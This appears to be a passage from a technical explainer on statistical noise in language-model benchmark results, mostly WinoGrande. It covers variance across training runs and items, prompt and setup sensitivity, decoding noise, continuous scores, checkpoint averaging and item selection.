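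Luck with particular items would by itself produce a spread of $\sqrt{0.05/1267}$, or 0.63 points, which is nearly all of the observed 0.67. Subtracting the variances leaves only 0.24 points for $r$. The item error $\sqrt{V/n}$ is 0.65 points, and including the runs raises the standard error to 0.68, so the gap is 2.1 standard errors from zero. Adding the full observed variance between runs to the item variance would have given a standard error of 0.85 points, with the gap only 1.7 standard errors from zero.

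### Resampling runs and items

Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula for the separate parts. It works like the paired bootstrap, but each round also draws $k$ runs of each recipe at random with replacement. Every run in a round is scored on the same drawn items, and the gap is the difference between the recipes' average accuracies.

Runs sometimes come in natural pairs, for instance when both recipes start from the same initial weights. The procedure then draws whole pairs, so that any random variation the two runs share cancels. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) shows how much this can help in a test of whether a model benefits from first training on artificial sequences of brackets. Over three seeds, the average score without this extra phase was 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5%, and the gain from adding it was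 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The gain varied less than the baseline score, although the difference between two unrelated scores would normally vary more than either score.

Resampling is convenient, but it doesn't fully remove the double counting. Luck with particular items adds to the spread of results when the procedure redraws the runs, again when it redraws the items, and a third time through the combination of the two. This excess is usually negligible with many runs and items, but in the example with three runs it would raise the standard error from 0.68 points to about 0.89, so the method would miss some real differences.

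Resampling three runs with replacement can also understate the variance between runs, by a third on average, because the same run is often drawn twice. The error matters most when whole runs differ greatly, as in the Greek study. For three runs on WinoGrande, the formula is the better choice if the item-by-item results are available.

### How little three runs reveal about the spread

Both methods depend on a spread estimated from the runs at hand, and a few runs estimate it very badly. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% limits for the true standard deviation $\sigma$ are

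$$s\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; s\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}},$$

where the two $\chi^2$ values are the points that cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom.

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 × measured | 32 × measured |
| 3 | 0.52 × measured | 6.3 × measured |
| 5 | 0.60 × measured | 2.9 × measured |
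| 10 | 0.69 × measured | 1.8 × measured |
| 20 | 0.76 × measured | 1.5 × measured |

The limits for the 4.4 points in the Greek study are 2.3 and 27.7, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos report. If the 0.3 points in the competition mathematics study is a standard deviation, its limits are about 0.2 and 1.9. The two ranges don't overlap, so the studies probably differ in their training-run noise, even though neither measured it well. This assumes that the scores are normally distributed, which is doubtful when one run in three collapses.

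The uncertainty also weakens the result in the invented WinoGrande example. Six runs are too few to rule out a true spread across seeds of twice the measured 0.67 points. With that spread, the standard error would rise from 0.68 to about 1.2 points, and the gap of 1.4 points would be well short of significance. A threshold of 1.96 standard errors is also too lenient with so few runs, so a result that only just passes it deserves little confidence.

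Even with a good estimate of the spread, a comparison may require too many runs to be practical. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, they would need about 11 runs per recipe to detect a difference of 6.3 points with 90% probability, and about 40 to detect a difference of 3.2 points.

Checkpoints are easier to collect in quantity than repeated training runs. Heineman and colleagues drew subsets from the last 30 checkpoints of a 7B model and compared each subset's standard deviation with that of all 30. On WinoGrande, the subset's standard deviation was within 20% of the full set's for 42% of five-checkpoint subsets, 67% of ten-checkpoint subsets, and 97% of 20-checkpoint subsets. The 97% overstates how reliable 20 checkpoints are, because each subset contains two-thirds of the set it is compared with. The standard deviation of 20 independent,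 normally distributed scores would fall within 20% of the true value about 78% of the time.

### Why a small spread is not a confidence interval

Suppose ten runs of a recipe average 77.0% on WinoGrande with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Dividing by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 0.1, so a results table might print 77.0 ± 0.1. This covers only the uncertainty in the recipe's average score on these 1,267 sentences. The standard error for its accuracy on sentences of this kind in general is still more than a point. If the 1,267 sentences happen to be easier than average, all ten scores will be close together but too high.

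Wang's warning about repeating a test on a fixed set of questions therefore applies to retraining as well.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points from the bracket training and concludes that the improvement does not depend on one lucky initialisation. The gains are good evidence for that conclusion, but all three were measured on the same test items, so their agreement does not show how large the gain would be on new ones.

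## Differences caused by how the test is run

Google's report on its first Gemma models, *Gemma* (2024), compares Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on WinoGrande twice. Mistral leads 74.2% to 72.3% in one table, while Gemma leads 79.0% to 78.4% in another, for which Hugging Face ran the tests. The models were the same in both tables, so Gemma's extra 6.7 points and Mistral's extra 4.2 come from the evaluation setup, meaning the prompt, worked examples, scoring rule, data split and software.

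By Wang's rule of thumb, the gap between two such models has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so neither lead is significant. If both tables use the same 1,267 validation items, item-sampling noise can't have caused the difference between each model's own two scores. Google's next report, *Gemma 2* (2024), labels Hugging Face's kind of score "5-shot", meaning that five solved examples precede each item in the prompt. The table with the lower scores specifies the standard scoring rule but not the number of examples.

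### How much each choice matters

The table shows how WinoGrande scores changed when testers varied one part of the setup. The GPT-3 figures are from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (OpenAI, 2020). The figures for DeepMind's Gopher and a smaller model in the same family are from *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2022).

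| Choice | Model | Accuracy | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation or test items | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 79.3%, 79.1% | 0.2 |
| 0, 1 or 50 worked examples | GPT-3 | 70.2%, 73.2%, 77.7% | 7.5 |
| 0, 1, 10 or 64 worked examples | Gopher (280B) | 71.1%, 69.2%, 71.4%, 74.6% | 5.4 |
| 0, 1, 10 or 64 worked examples | Gopher family (7B) | 64.6%, 62.1%, 63.1%, 62.0% | 2.6 |
| Worst and best scoring rule and prompt format | Gopher family (7B) | 59.7%, 62.0% | 2.3 |

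Whether a model is scored on the validation or test split seems to matter little on average. Gevers and colleagues labelled 100 of the test items by hand and ran 18 models on them. The models averaged 67.6%, compared with 67.8% on the validation items. For most models the two scores were within five points of each other, about one standard error for 100 items, although one model's scores differed by 14 points. But when one model is scored on validation items and another on test items, a paired comparison is impossible because the items are different. For two models near 80%, the standard error of the gap is then 1.5 points, so the gap must reach 2.9 points to be significant.

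Worked examples have the largest effect in the table, and its direction depends on the model. GPT-3 gained from a single example, Gopher lost almost two points from one, and the 7B model did best with none, so no standard correction can turn a 0-shot score into a 5-shot one. The choice of examples seems to matter less than the number. Li and colleagues redrew the examples between 5 and 10 times and found very little variation.

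For the last row, Li and colleagues tried different prompt formats, several scoring rules (including the sum of the log-probabilities and their average per token), and scoring the whole text instead of just the answer. The same choices moved HellaSwag scores by 19.7 points and PIQA scores by 16.2. WinoGrande is probably less sensitive because its two filled-in sentences differ by only a word or two, while the answers in the other tests can differ greatly in length. The 2.3 points for WinoGrande may still be too low, because Li and colleagues changed one kind of choice at a time. They also report 64.6% elsewhere for what appears to be the same 7B model, above the "best" score of 62.0%.

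There is less evidence on the remaining choices. Gevers and colleagues found in preliminary tests that comparing probabilities worked better than prompting a model for an answer, but they give no figures. They also tried scoring the probability of the candidate answers instead of the words after the blank, and every model did worse. They did this on paraphrased sentences, so the effect of the scoring rule can't be separated from the effect of the new wording.

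Even scores with the same label can differ. Kotawala's leaderboard data have Gemma-7B at 78.45% and Llama-3-8B at 77.11%, a gap of 1.34 points, while *Gemma 2* lists 5-shot scores of 79.0% and 76.1%, a gap of 2.9 points. With a paired standard error of 1.06 points, the 1.34-point gap isn't significant, but the 2.9-point gap would be. According to *Gemma 2*, its Llama scores come from either the Hugging Face leaderboard or Meta's blog post, so a reader can't tell whether the two models were tested under the same conditions.

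### Published scores and new measurements

Gevers and colleagues cite published WinoGrande scores and then measure some of the same models themselves. The table adds published scores from the two Gemma reports for three other models in their study.

| Model | Published | Measured by Gevers and colleagues | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69.2% | 69% | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 72% | 1 |
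| Llama 2 70B | 80.2% | 78% | 2 |
| Pythia 12B | 66.6% | 63% | 4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 71.3% | 68% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.6% | 74% | 7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 83.7% | 66% | 18 |

The published score for Llama 2 70B may be from the test items. The difference between two scores on separate sets of these sizes has a standard error of 1.5 points, so sampling could easily explain the two-point difference. If both scores are from the validation items, sampling can't explain any of the difference, and some change in the setup caused the model to answer about 28 fewer items correctly.

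For Gemma 2 27B, however, the difference of 17.7 points is about 11 standard errors, even if the two scores are from separate items. Leaving out the 82 items that Gevers and colleagues judged faulty could have lowered the score by 1.1 points at most. The published score is 5-shot, and Gevers and colleagues don't state how many worked examples they used. Using none could account for several points, but none of the effects in the previous table comes close to 17.7.

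In the paper's tests, the 27B model did worse than the 9B and 2B models from the same family on the validation items, on the 100 test items and on 100 sentences from the original Winograd Schema Challenge. Because the deficit appears in all three sets, the validation items are not the cause. Numerical precision, a software fault or a detail of the input format could each produce such a deficit, but the paper doesn't contain enough information to tell which one did.

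Gemma 2 27B is 3.5 points ahead of Llama 2 70B in the published scores and 12 points behind it in the new ones. Both gaps are well above the significance threshold, so a significance test would have supported either ranking.

### Prompt sensitivity from 2020 to 2026

Accuracy on the version of the Winograd Schema Challenge in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, rose from 64% to 89% when RoBERTa replaced BERT. In *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) suspected that part of the increase came from a change in the task. The older method asked a model whether a pronoun referred to one given noun, while the newer one let it compare all the candidate nouns and pick the best.

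Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models in six setups between these two methods, with 60 runs for each. Framing the task as multiple choice added 2 to 6 points, and all the changes together added 21 points for RoBERTa. The validation set had only 104 items, so a 2-point gain is about two more correct answers, but a 21-point gain is far too large to be due to chance. On WinoGrande, they found no clear benefit from the multiple-choice framing alone.

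Recent models are still sensitive to the prompt. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed the questions of six multiple-choice tests in ways that preserve the meaning, and had models reply with a letter. WinoGrande was not one of the tests. For each kind of change, they report the average drop from the original prompt to the worst variant, in points:

| Model | Typos, spacing and similar | Padding around the prompt | Paraphrases |
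|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

The padding column is the most relevant to published comparisons, because two testing programs may well differ by a space or a line break, while nobody adds typos to a standard benchmark. The drops are worst cases, each based on the lowest of several noisy scores, so they exaggerate the typical effect. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, but that figure must depend partly on how close the models' scores were before the change.

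*Gemma 2* reports a more typical measure, the standard deviation of MMLU scores over 12 combinations of prompt format and scoring method. It was between 0.7 and 1.0 points for the Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and 6.9 for Mistral 7B. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the standard error from the choice of questions is only about 0.4 points, and on a test that long the format can add more error than that.

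### Item noise and decoding noise

When a model writes out its answer, decoding noise can make it get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. As before, let $u$ be the probability that the model gets a particular item right, and $p$ its true accuracy, which is the average of $u$ over all items. Wang splits the variance of a single right-or-wrong result into two parts:

$$\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{average of } u^2 - p^2}_{\text{items}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } u(1-u)}_{\text{decoding}}.$$

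The item part is the variance of $u$, which measures how much the items differ in difficulty for this model. The decoding part measures how unpredictable the model's answer to a given item is. The two parts add up to $p - p^2$ because the average of $u^2$ cancels.

Under the standard WinoGrande rule, the software compares two fixed sums of log-probabilities, so $u$ is 0 or 1 for every item. This makes $u(1-u)$ zero, and all the variance comes from the items. In practice, a little decoding noise can remain because different hardware rounds numbers differently, which may change the answer on an item where the two candidates are almost tied.

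Suppose one model always gets the same 75% of WinoGrande items right, while another has a 75% chance on every item. A single run has a standard error of 1.2 points for both, because the standard error depends only on overall accuracy for a given number of items. If a tester repeats the run, the first model's score stays the same and the second's varies with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Generating answers therefore doesn't make a single score a worse estimate of general accuracy, provided that accuracy is unchanged, but part of the error will vary between reruns, and averaging them can reduce it.

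Real models that generate answers fall between these two. If $u$ follows the beta distribution that Wang found to fit many tests, the item and decoding parts are equal. When two models are compared, decoding noise is usually larger because pairing cancels much of the item noise. It cancels none of the decoding noise, since the two models' random word choices are unrelated. For gaps between models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to items was typically less than half the standard error due to decoding.

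The balance between decoding noise and item noise also depends on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. On CRUXEval, a test of reading computer code, most of the noise was decoding noise at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise at 0.2. The total was about the same, so lowering the temperature made the scores more repeatable but not much better at predicting performance on other questions.

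### Mathematics tests with 30 or 40 questions

Decoding noise is most visible on very short tests. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the decoding seed. Two of their tests were math competitions, AIME'24 with 30 questions (3.3 percentage points each) and AMC'23 with 40 (2.5 points each).

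They report a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 points. The 15 is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because a model that answers 30 questions independently can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, even if it has a 50% chance of getting each one right. Their main results use ten runs per model, and the standard deviations on AIME'24 are between 0 and 8.9 points.

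Wang's split can be used to estimate how much error those reruns don't capture. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, averaged 28.7% on the 30 questions of AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. For one run at that accuracy, the total standard error is $\sqrt{0.287 \times 0.713/30}$, or 8.3 points. Subtracting the variance between runs from the total variance leaves a standard error of 6.7 points from the choice of questions. Averaging ten runs cuts the decoding error to 1.5 points, but the total only falls to 6.9.

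Several published improvements disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests. OpenRS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests after further training three versions of the same small model. In the new AIME'24 runs, those versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the original. Another model, DeepScaleR, kept a clear advantage across the tests.

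Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computing clusters and found that AIME'24 scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Much of this may be ordinary decoding noise. If each cluster's score is an average of ten runs, the highest and lowest of the five averages would typically differ by four or five points from decoding noise alone.

### Errors that more items do not reduce

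The usual standard error shrinks as a test gets longer, but an error from the prompt does not, because every item uses the same prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies this argument to tests in which another language model, the judge, grades the answers. Leaving out some smaller terms for interactions, the squared standard error of an average score is

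$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judges}}}{M}$$

for $N$ items, $V$ prompt wordings and $M$ judges. Most published error bars contain only the first term. In Messing's safety and political tasks they were 53% to 70% too small, so the full standard error was two to three times the reported one. (Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, quotes Messing's range as 40% to 60%, but the current version of Messing's paper has the higher figures.)

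More data can make confidence intervals less likely to contain the true value. In a simulation of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers, Messing used one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 matches, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time, less often than with 100 matches. The true value was the average over three judges and five prompts, but the extra matches narrowed the interval around the result for that particular judge and prompt.

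These percentages don't carry over to WinoGrande, which needs no judge. In the safety task, differences between judges accounted for most of the variance, while the prompt's own effect accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing's results for MMLU are more comparable because MMLU also has an answer key. Four prompt wordings gave accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3%, and prompts explained only 2.7% of the variance. That share is low partly because the analysis used just 200 questions, which made the item error large. Messing excluded a fifth wording that didn't ask for a letter, for which the software cut off many of the answers. Including it and counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%.

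Suppose that changes in prompt wording move a WinoGrande score with a standard deviation of one point. At 75% accuracy, the standard error from the sampling of items is 1.2 points, and including prompt variation raises it to 1.6. The usual error bar reflects only the sampling of items, so it is 23% too small. On a test as long as HellaSwag, including prompt variation would raise the standard error from 0.43 to 1.09 points, so the usual error bar would be 60% too small.

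A change in how the test is run affects the gap between two models only if it changes their scores by different amounts. The change of setup in *Gemma* raised both models' scores by at least 4.2 points, but Gemma's score rose 2.5 points more than the other model's, which reversed the ranking.

### Settings that must match

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend giving each model the temperature that suits it best, and Li and colleagues recommend the same for prompt formats. This is reasonable if the tester tries the same number of settings for both models and chooses among them using other items, such as WinoGrande's training set. Choosing the settings that score best on the test items themselves inflates the reported accuracy. If the standard deviation across formats is one point, as *Gemma 2* reported for its 27B model on MMLU, the best of 12 formats would be about 1.6 points above the average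 by luck alone.

Two WinoGrande scores are comparable only if the test was run the same way for both models. If a published score doesn't come with details of how the test was run, rerunning both models is safest.

- The items: validation or test, and any exclusions.
- The worked examples: how many, which ones and in what order.
- The prompt: its exact text, including spaces, line breaks and any chat formatting.
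- The scoring rule: which words the software scores, and whether it adds or averages their log-probabilities.
- The software version and the numerical precision of the weights.
- For generated answers: the temperature and other sampling settings, the length limit, the number of runs, and the method for extracting the answer from the text.

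## Ways to reduce the noise and what they cost

Testing two models in exactly the same way removes differences in setup, but the choice of items and random variation in training can still hide an accuracy gap of one or two percentage points on WinoGrande. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce this noise, most of which take less work than writing thousands of new sentences. Each method removes only part of the noise, and some also change what the test measures.

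### Probabilities instead of right or wrong

Accuracy throws away most of what the testing software has computed. In the invented figures for the surgeon item, the rest of the sentence had a summed log-probability of −8.4 with Maria, the right answer, and −9.1 with Sarah. Maria's share of the total probability is then

$$\frac{e^{-8.4}}{e^{-8.4}+e^{-9.1}} = 0.67.$$

The share would be 0.97 if Sarah's sum were −12.0 and barely above 0.50 if it were −8.401, but accuracy counts each of the three cases as one right answer. Averaging the share over all items gives a continuous score that also rises when a model improves on items it already got right or still gets wrong.

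Bits per byte is another continuous score, and lower is better. It uses only the right answer, and equals the negative base-2 logarithm of the answer's probability divided by the length of the text in bytes (one per letter or space in plain English). Maria's −8.4 corresponds to 12.1 bits, and "always got the easier cases" takes 28 bytes with the space before it, so the result is 0.43 bits per byte.

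Neither score requires extra computation on WinoGrande, because the standard rule already uses these probabilities. McNemar's test no longer applies, but the paired bootstrap and the paired standard error still work.

Continuous scores can also remove decoding noise. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, recommends them for tests where the model answers immediately with a letter. The probability of the right letter equals the share of right answers the model would give over endless repeats, so using it as the item's score leaves the expected result unchanged. This doesn't work if the model reasons first, because the letter's probability then depends on the reasoning sampled in that run. Scoring with the standard WinoGrande rule involves practically no decoding noise.

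### Two versions of the signal-to-noise ratio

The usual argument for continuous scores is that they have a higher signal-to-noise ratio, but researchers define this ratio in different ways. Madaan and colleagues divide the average score of their ten 7B models by the standard deviation across training seeds. Continuous scores had the higher ratio on every test for which they calculated both kinds. The two right-hand columns of the table show the ratios if we subtract the chance level from the average before dividing.

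| Benchmark | Accuracy | Continuous score | Accuracy, above chance | Continuous score, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 608 | 1,921 | 391 | 226 |
| PIQA | 199 | 1,641 | 70 | 53 |
| SIQA | 92 | 387 | 26 | 34 |
| ARC-Challenge | 46 | 382 | 17 | 26 |
| COPA | 39 | 662 | 14 | 46 |

A model that gave both PIQA options the same probability would have a continuous score of 0.50, and the ten models averaged 0.517. Nearly all of the "signal" in PIQA's ratio of 1,641 therefore comes from the chance level. With the chance level subtracted, accuracy has the better ratio on HellaSwag and PIQA, and the continuous score's advantage on the other three benchmarks is much smaller.

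There is a further problem with using an average score as the signal. If every model scored exactly 70% on a test, the ratio would be very high, but the test would be useless for comparing them. Heineman and colleagues therefore measure the signal by how far apart different models are:

$$\frac{(\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score})\,/\,\text{average score}}{\text{standard deviation across late checkpoints}\,/\,\text{average score}}.$$

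The highest and lowest scores come from 25 models of the same size, each trained on a different dataset. Heineman and colleagues also report decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that small and large models rank in the same order. The table compares accuracy with bits per byte. Its signal-to-noise ratios are for models with one billion parameters, and its decision accuracy figures show how well 150-million-parameter versions predict the ranking of those models.

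| Benchmark | Ratio, accuracy | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, accuracy | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| SIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 | 3.6 | 49.7% | 75.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

WinoGrande is an exception here, because its ratio fell under bits per byte even though its decision accuracy rose from chance level to 75%. On CommonsenseQA, the ratio rose almost eightfold, but decision accuracy fell slightly. Across benchmarks scored in the usual way, the ratio predicts decision accuracy fairly well (R² = 0.63), but it is a poor guide to whether changing the score will help on a particular benchmark.

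The ratio also depends on which models are compared. For WinoGrande accuracy, Heineman and colleagues found a ratio of 14.1 among open models trained with about as much compute as a 1.5B model trained on 4 trillion tokens, and 6.6 among models comparable to their 32B model. These models came from different developers, so their scores probably varied more than those of models that differ only in their training data.

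### Whether a better continuous score means more right answers

Bits per byte can improve even when a model's answer changes from right to wrong, so it may not suit someone who wants to know which model answers more items correctly. Suppose that further training changes the sums for the surgeon item from −8.4 to −7.9 for Maria and from −9.1 to −7.8 for Sarah. Bits per byte improves from 0.43 to 0.41 because the model has become better at predicting sentences like this one, but the model now chooses Sarah, which is wrong. The right answer's share of the probability falls from 67% to 48%, so that measure would reveal the problem.

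The decision accuracies above only partly test this objection. SIQA's rose from 55% to 80%, so bits per byte gives a more stable ranking there. PIQA's fell from 73.3% to 72.7%, a difference of two of the 300 dataset pairs, so the higher signal-to-noise ratio brought no benefit. In each comparison, Heineman and colleagues scored the small and large models in the same way. WinoGrande's 75% therefore shows that bits per byte at 150 million parameters predicts bits per byte at a billion, but not whether it predicts accuracy.

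In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets, in 14 sizes and with three training seeds each. They ranked the datasets by the small models' continuous scores and compared that ranking with the one based on the billion-parameter models' average accuracy. When the small models were very small, the probability of the right answer predicted the final ranking better than accuracy did on five of ten multiple-choice tests. Accuracy tended to become the better predictor as the small models' compute approached that of the billion-parameter models.

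The combined probability of all the options, right and wrong, worked about as well as the probability of the right answer. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the combined probability may reflect how much text from the test's subject area a model has seen. This measure can help in choosing training data, but it is weak evidence that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

Some programming and mathematics tests are too hard for small models. On two such programming tests, scoring the small models by the probability they assigned to the right answer raised decision accuracy from a trivial level to about 80%. On two mathematics tests, this made little difference unless the large models were also scored by probability, in which case decision accuracy exceeded 80%. The objection therefore holds for mathematics, where the small models' probability scores predicted the large models' probability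 scores much better than their accuracy.

Magnusson and colleagues included WinoGrande in the ten multiple-choice tests, but it isn't among those they single out as more than 80% predictable from very small models. A continuous WinoGrande score is useful extra evidence when comparing training recipes on small models, but it can't replace accuracy in a claim about how often a model answers correctly.

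Continuous scores are also less suitable for comparing models trained in different ways, since fine-tuning can make a model more confident without changing its choices. Wang gives an example in which one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 90% chance. If each model answers every question many times and submits its most common answer, both get everything right.

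### Averaging over checkpoints

A model's score rises and falls slightly from one checkpoint to the next, even at the end of training. Averaging the scores of the last $k$ checkpoints reduces this noise by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ if their fluctuations are independent. OLMo 2 13B's WinoGrande score, for example, varied by about 0.7 points between late checkpoints. The gap between two models with that much noise would fluctuate by about 1.0 points, and averaging five checkpoints of each would reduce that to about 0.4. The real reduction may be smaller because neighbouring checkpoints share much of their training.

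Heineman and colleagues averaged the last five checkpoints and used models with 60 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with a billion. For the average of all 30 tests, decision accuracy rose from 62% to 77% with the usual scores and from about 69% to 71% with bits per byte. Individual tests changed much less. Decision accuracy on WinoGrande fell from 50.5% to 49.0% when models were scored by accuracy and rose from 73.2% to 74.0% with bits per byte. They state that averaging helped on all but two tests, but their main table shows slight declines on five when both sizes are averaged.

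The method was more consistently useful for deciding whether to stop a training run early. Heineman and colleagues ranked billion-parameter models partway through training and checked whether the ranking matched the final one. Smoothing each model's scores over time improved the match at almost every stage.

Averaging can help much more when models write out their answers. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 after averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints. Most of the noise in that comparison was decoding noise, which averaging reduces. The item error was only about a sixth as large.

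Averaging repeated answers from a single model has a similar effect. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired test. A paired test lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging enough repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Averaging scores across checkpoints doesn't remove item-sampling noise or differences between training runs. In *DataDecide*, the standard deviation between runs reached 2 points for some of the billion-parameter recipes. The average also describes several versions of a model rather than the one users get. Calculating it requires saved checkpoints, which developers often don't release.

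### Answer texts instead of option letters

Madaan and colleagues trained 7B models whose MMLU scores varied less than half as much between seeds when the evaluation compared the probabilities of the options' texts instead of the letters A to D. In this cloze format, the prompt contains the question but not the options. Small models often can't match an answer to its letter, even when they give the right text the highest probability.

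The 7B models' average accuracy was 37.5% with the answer texts and 25.9% with the answer letters. Madaan and colleagues measured how steadily scores rose during training with a rank correlation between score and training time, which is 1 if every checkpoint beat the one before. It was 0.95 with the texts and 0.09 with the letters.

The letters work better for larger models. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13B model, its score with the letters jumped after about 800 billion tokens and then stayed above its score with the texts. Llama 3 70B got 78.7% with the letters and 60.6% with the texts. Across 70 models, scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.92, so a model's score with the texts is a good rough guide to its score with the letters. But a high correlation over a wide range of models doesn't mean that both formats will rank two models a point apart in the same order.

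WinoGrande's standard scoring rule already compares texts, so it has this advantage. A tester who switches to a version with the answers A and B, such as EvalScope's, loses the advantage, which makes switching a bad choice for small models.

### Choosing the most informative items

Some items reveal more about a model than others. An item that every model gets right is no help in a comparison, so a carefully chosen set of 100 might be worth more than a random 100. Item response theory, which testing organisations developed for human exams, provides a way to choose. In its simplest useful form, the probability that a model gets an item right is

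$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha\theta - \beta)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $\beta$ reflects the item's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Take an item with $\beta = 0$ and two models with abilities of −0.5 and 0.5. If $\alpha$ is 3, their chances of getting it right are 18% and 82%. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, they are 44% and 56%, and the result reveals little about which model is stronger. The formula also lets a weak model's chance fall to zero, which doesn't suit WinoGrande, where guessing succeeds half the time.

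The 2024 method tinyBenchmarks estimates these numbers from the results of many existing models, allowing for several kinds of ability instead of one. It then groups items with similar values, picks 100 representative items and weights each by the size of its group. A refined version also uses the formula to predict the new model's results on the remaining items.

Madaan and colleagues tested both versions on their own models. On HellaSwag, the seed spread rose from 0.21 points with all 10,042 items to 2.06 with the 100 selected items and 2.42 with the refined version. A random 100 would have an expected spread of about 2.1, so the selection was no improvement over random sampling. It did somewhat better on ARC-Challenge, where the spread was 1.8 points, compared with about 2.7 for a random 100. The basic version also overestimated accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 6.5 points, and the refined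 version reduced that error to 2.6.

The chosen items were less reliable for ranking models. On HellaSwag, the basic version reversed the order of 6% of model pairs among 70 models, and the refined version reversed 10%. Among the 14 strongest models, these figures rose to 15% and 31%. The reversal rate was also higher among the strongest models on GSM8K, but it was lower on ARC-Challenge.

One reason for such failures may be that the items that best distinguish between weak models are often poor at distinguishing between strong ones. Madaan and colleagues measured each item's discrimination, the correlation between models' results on that item and their overall scores. Some items had zero discrimination among the weaker models, which all got them wrong, but distinguished between the stronger ones. Removing up to a fifth of the items, starting with those with the lowest discrimination, reduced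 the standard error only modestly and shifted the average accuracy.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, compared tinyBenchmarks and three other selection methods with random sampling. For each method, they looked for the smallest gap between two models on the full benchmark at which the small set put the same model ahead at least 80% of the time. With ten items, no method reached 80% for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, and the best method, Anchor Points, needed a gap of about four points. Anchor Points groups items on which models' confidence varies together and takes one from the centre of each group. With 250 items or more, random sampling, which doesn't require results from other models, was about as good as the selection methods.

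Scoring the better model higher 80% of the time requires a true gap of only 0.84 standard errors, while finding a significant gap 80% of the time requires 2.80. For Gemma and Llama on the full WinoGrande set, those gaps are 0.9 and 3.0 points. A small set that meets the lower standard is good enough for discarding weak candidates during development, but not for publishing a ranking.

### How 16 subjects can beat all of MMLU

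Heineman and colleagues had more success selecting whole subjects. They ranked the 57 subjects in MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and added them one at a time, starting with the highest. A set of 16 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test, and its decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher. On AutoBencher, a set of machine-written questions, using only the top six subjects raised decision accuracy by 5 points.

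More items of the same kind make it easier to distinguish two models, but a larger benchmark can make it harder if the models are equally accurate on the added items, because the gap may shrink more than the standard error does. Suppose two models differ by 2 points on 1,000 items and disagree on 14% of them. The paired standard error is 1.2 points, so the gap is 1.7 standard errors. Now add 1,000 items from another subject, on which the models also disagree 14% of the time but are equally accurate. The standard error falls to 0.8 points, but the gap falls to 1 point, which is only 1.2 standard errors.

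The 2.6-point improvement may be overstated because Heineman and colleagues seem to have used the same models to choose the subjects and to measure the improvement, which favours the chosen set. They also suggest that a low ratio may indicate faulty questions, because ten of the 20 subjects with the most errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This evidence is weak, since about seven would be expected there by chance.

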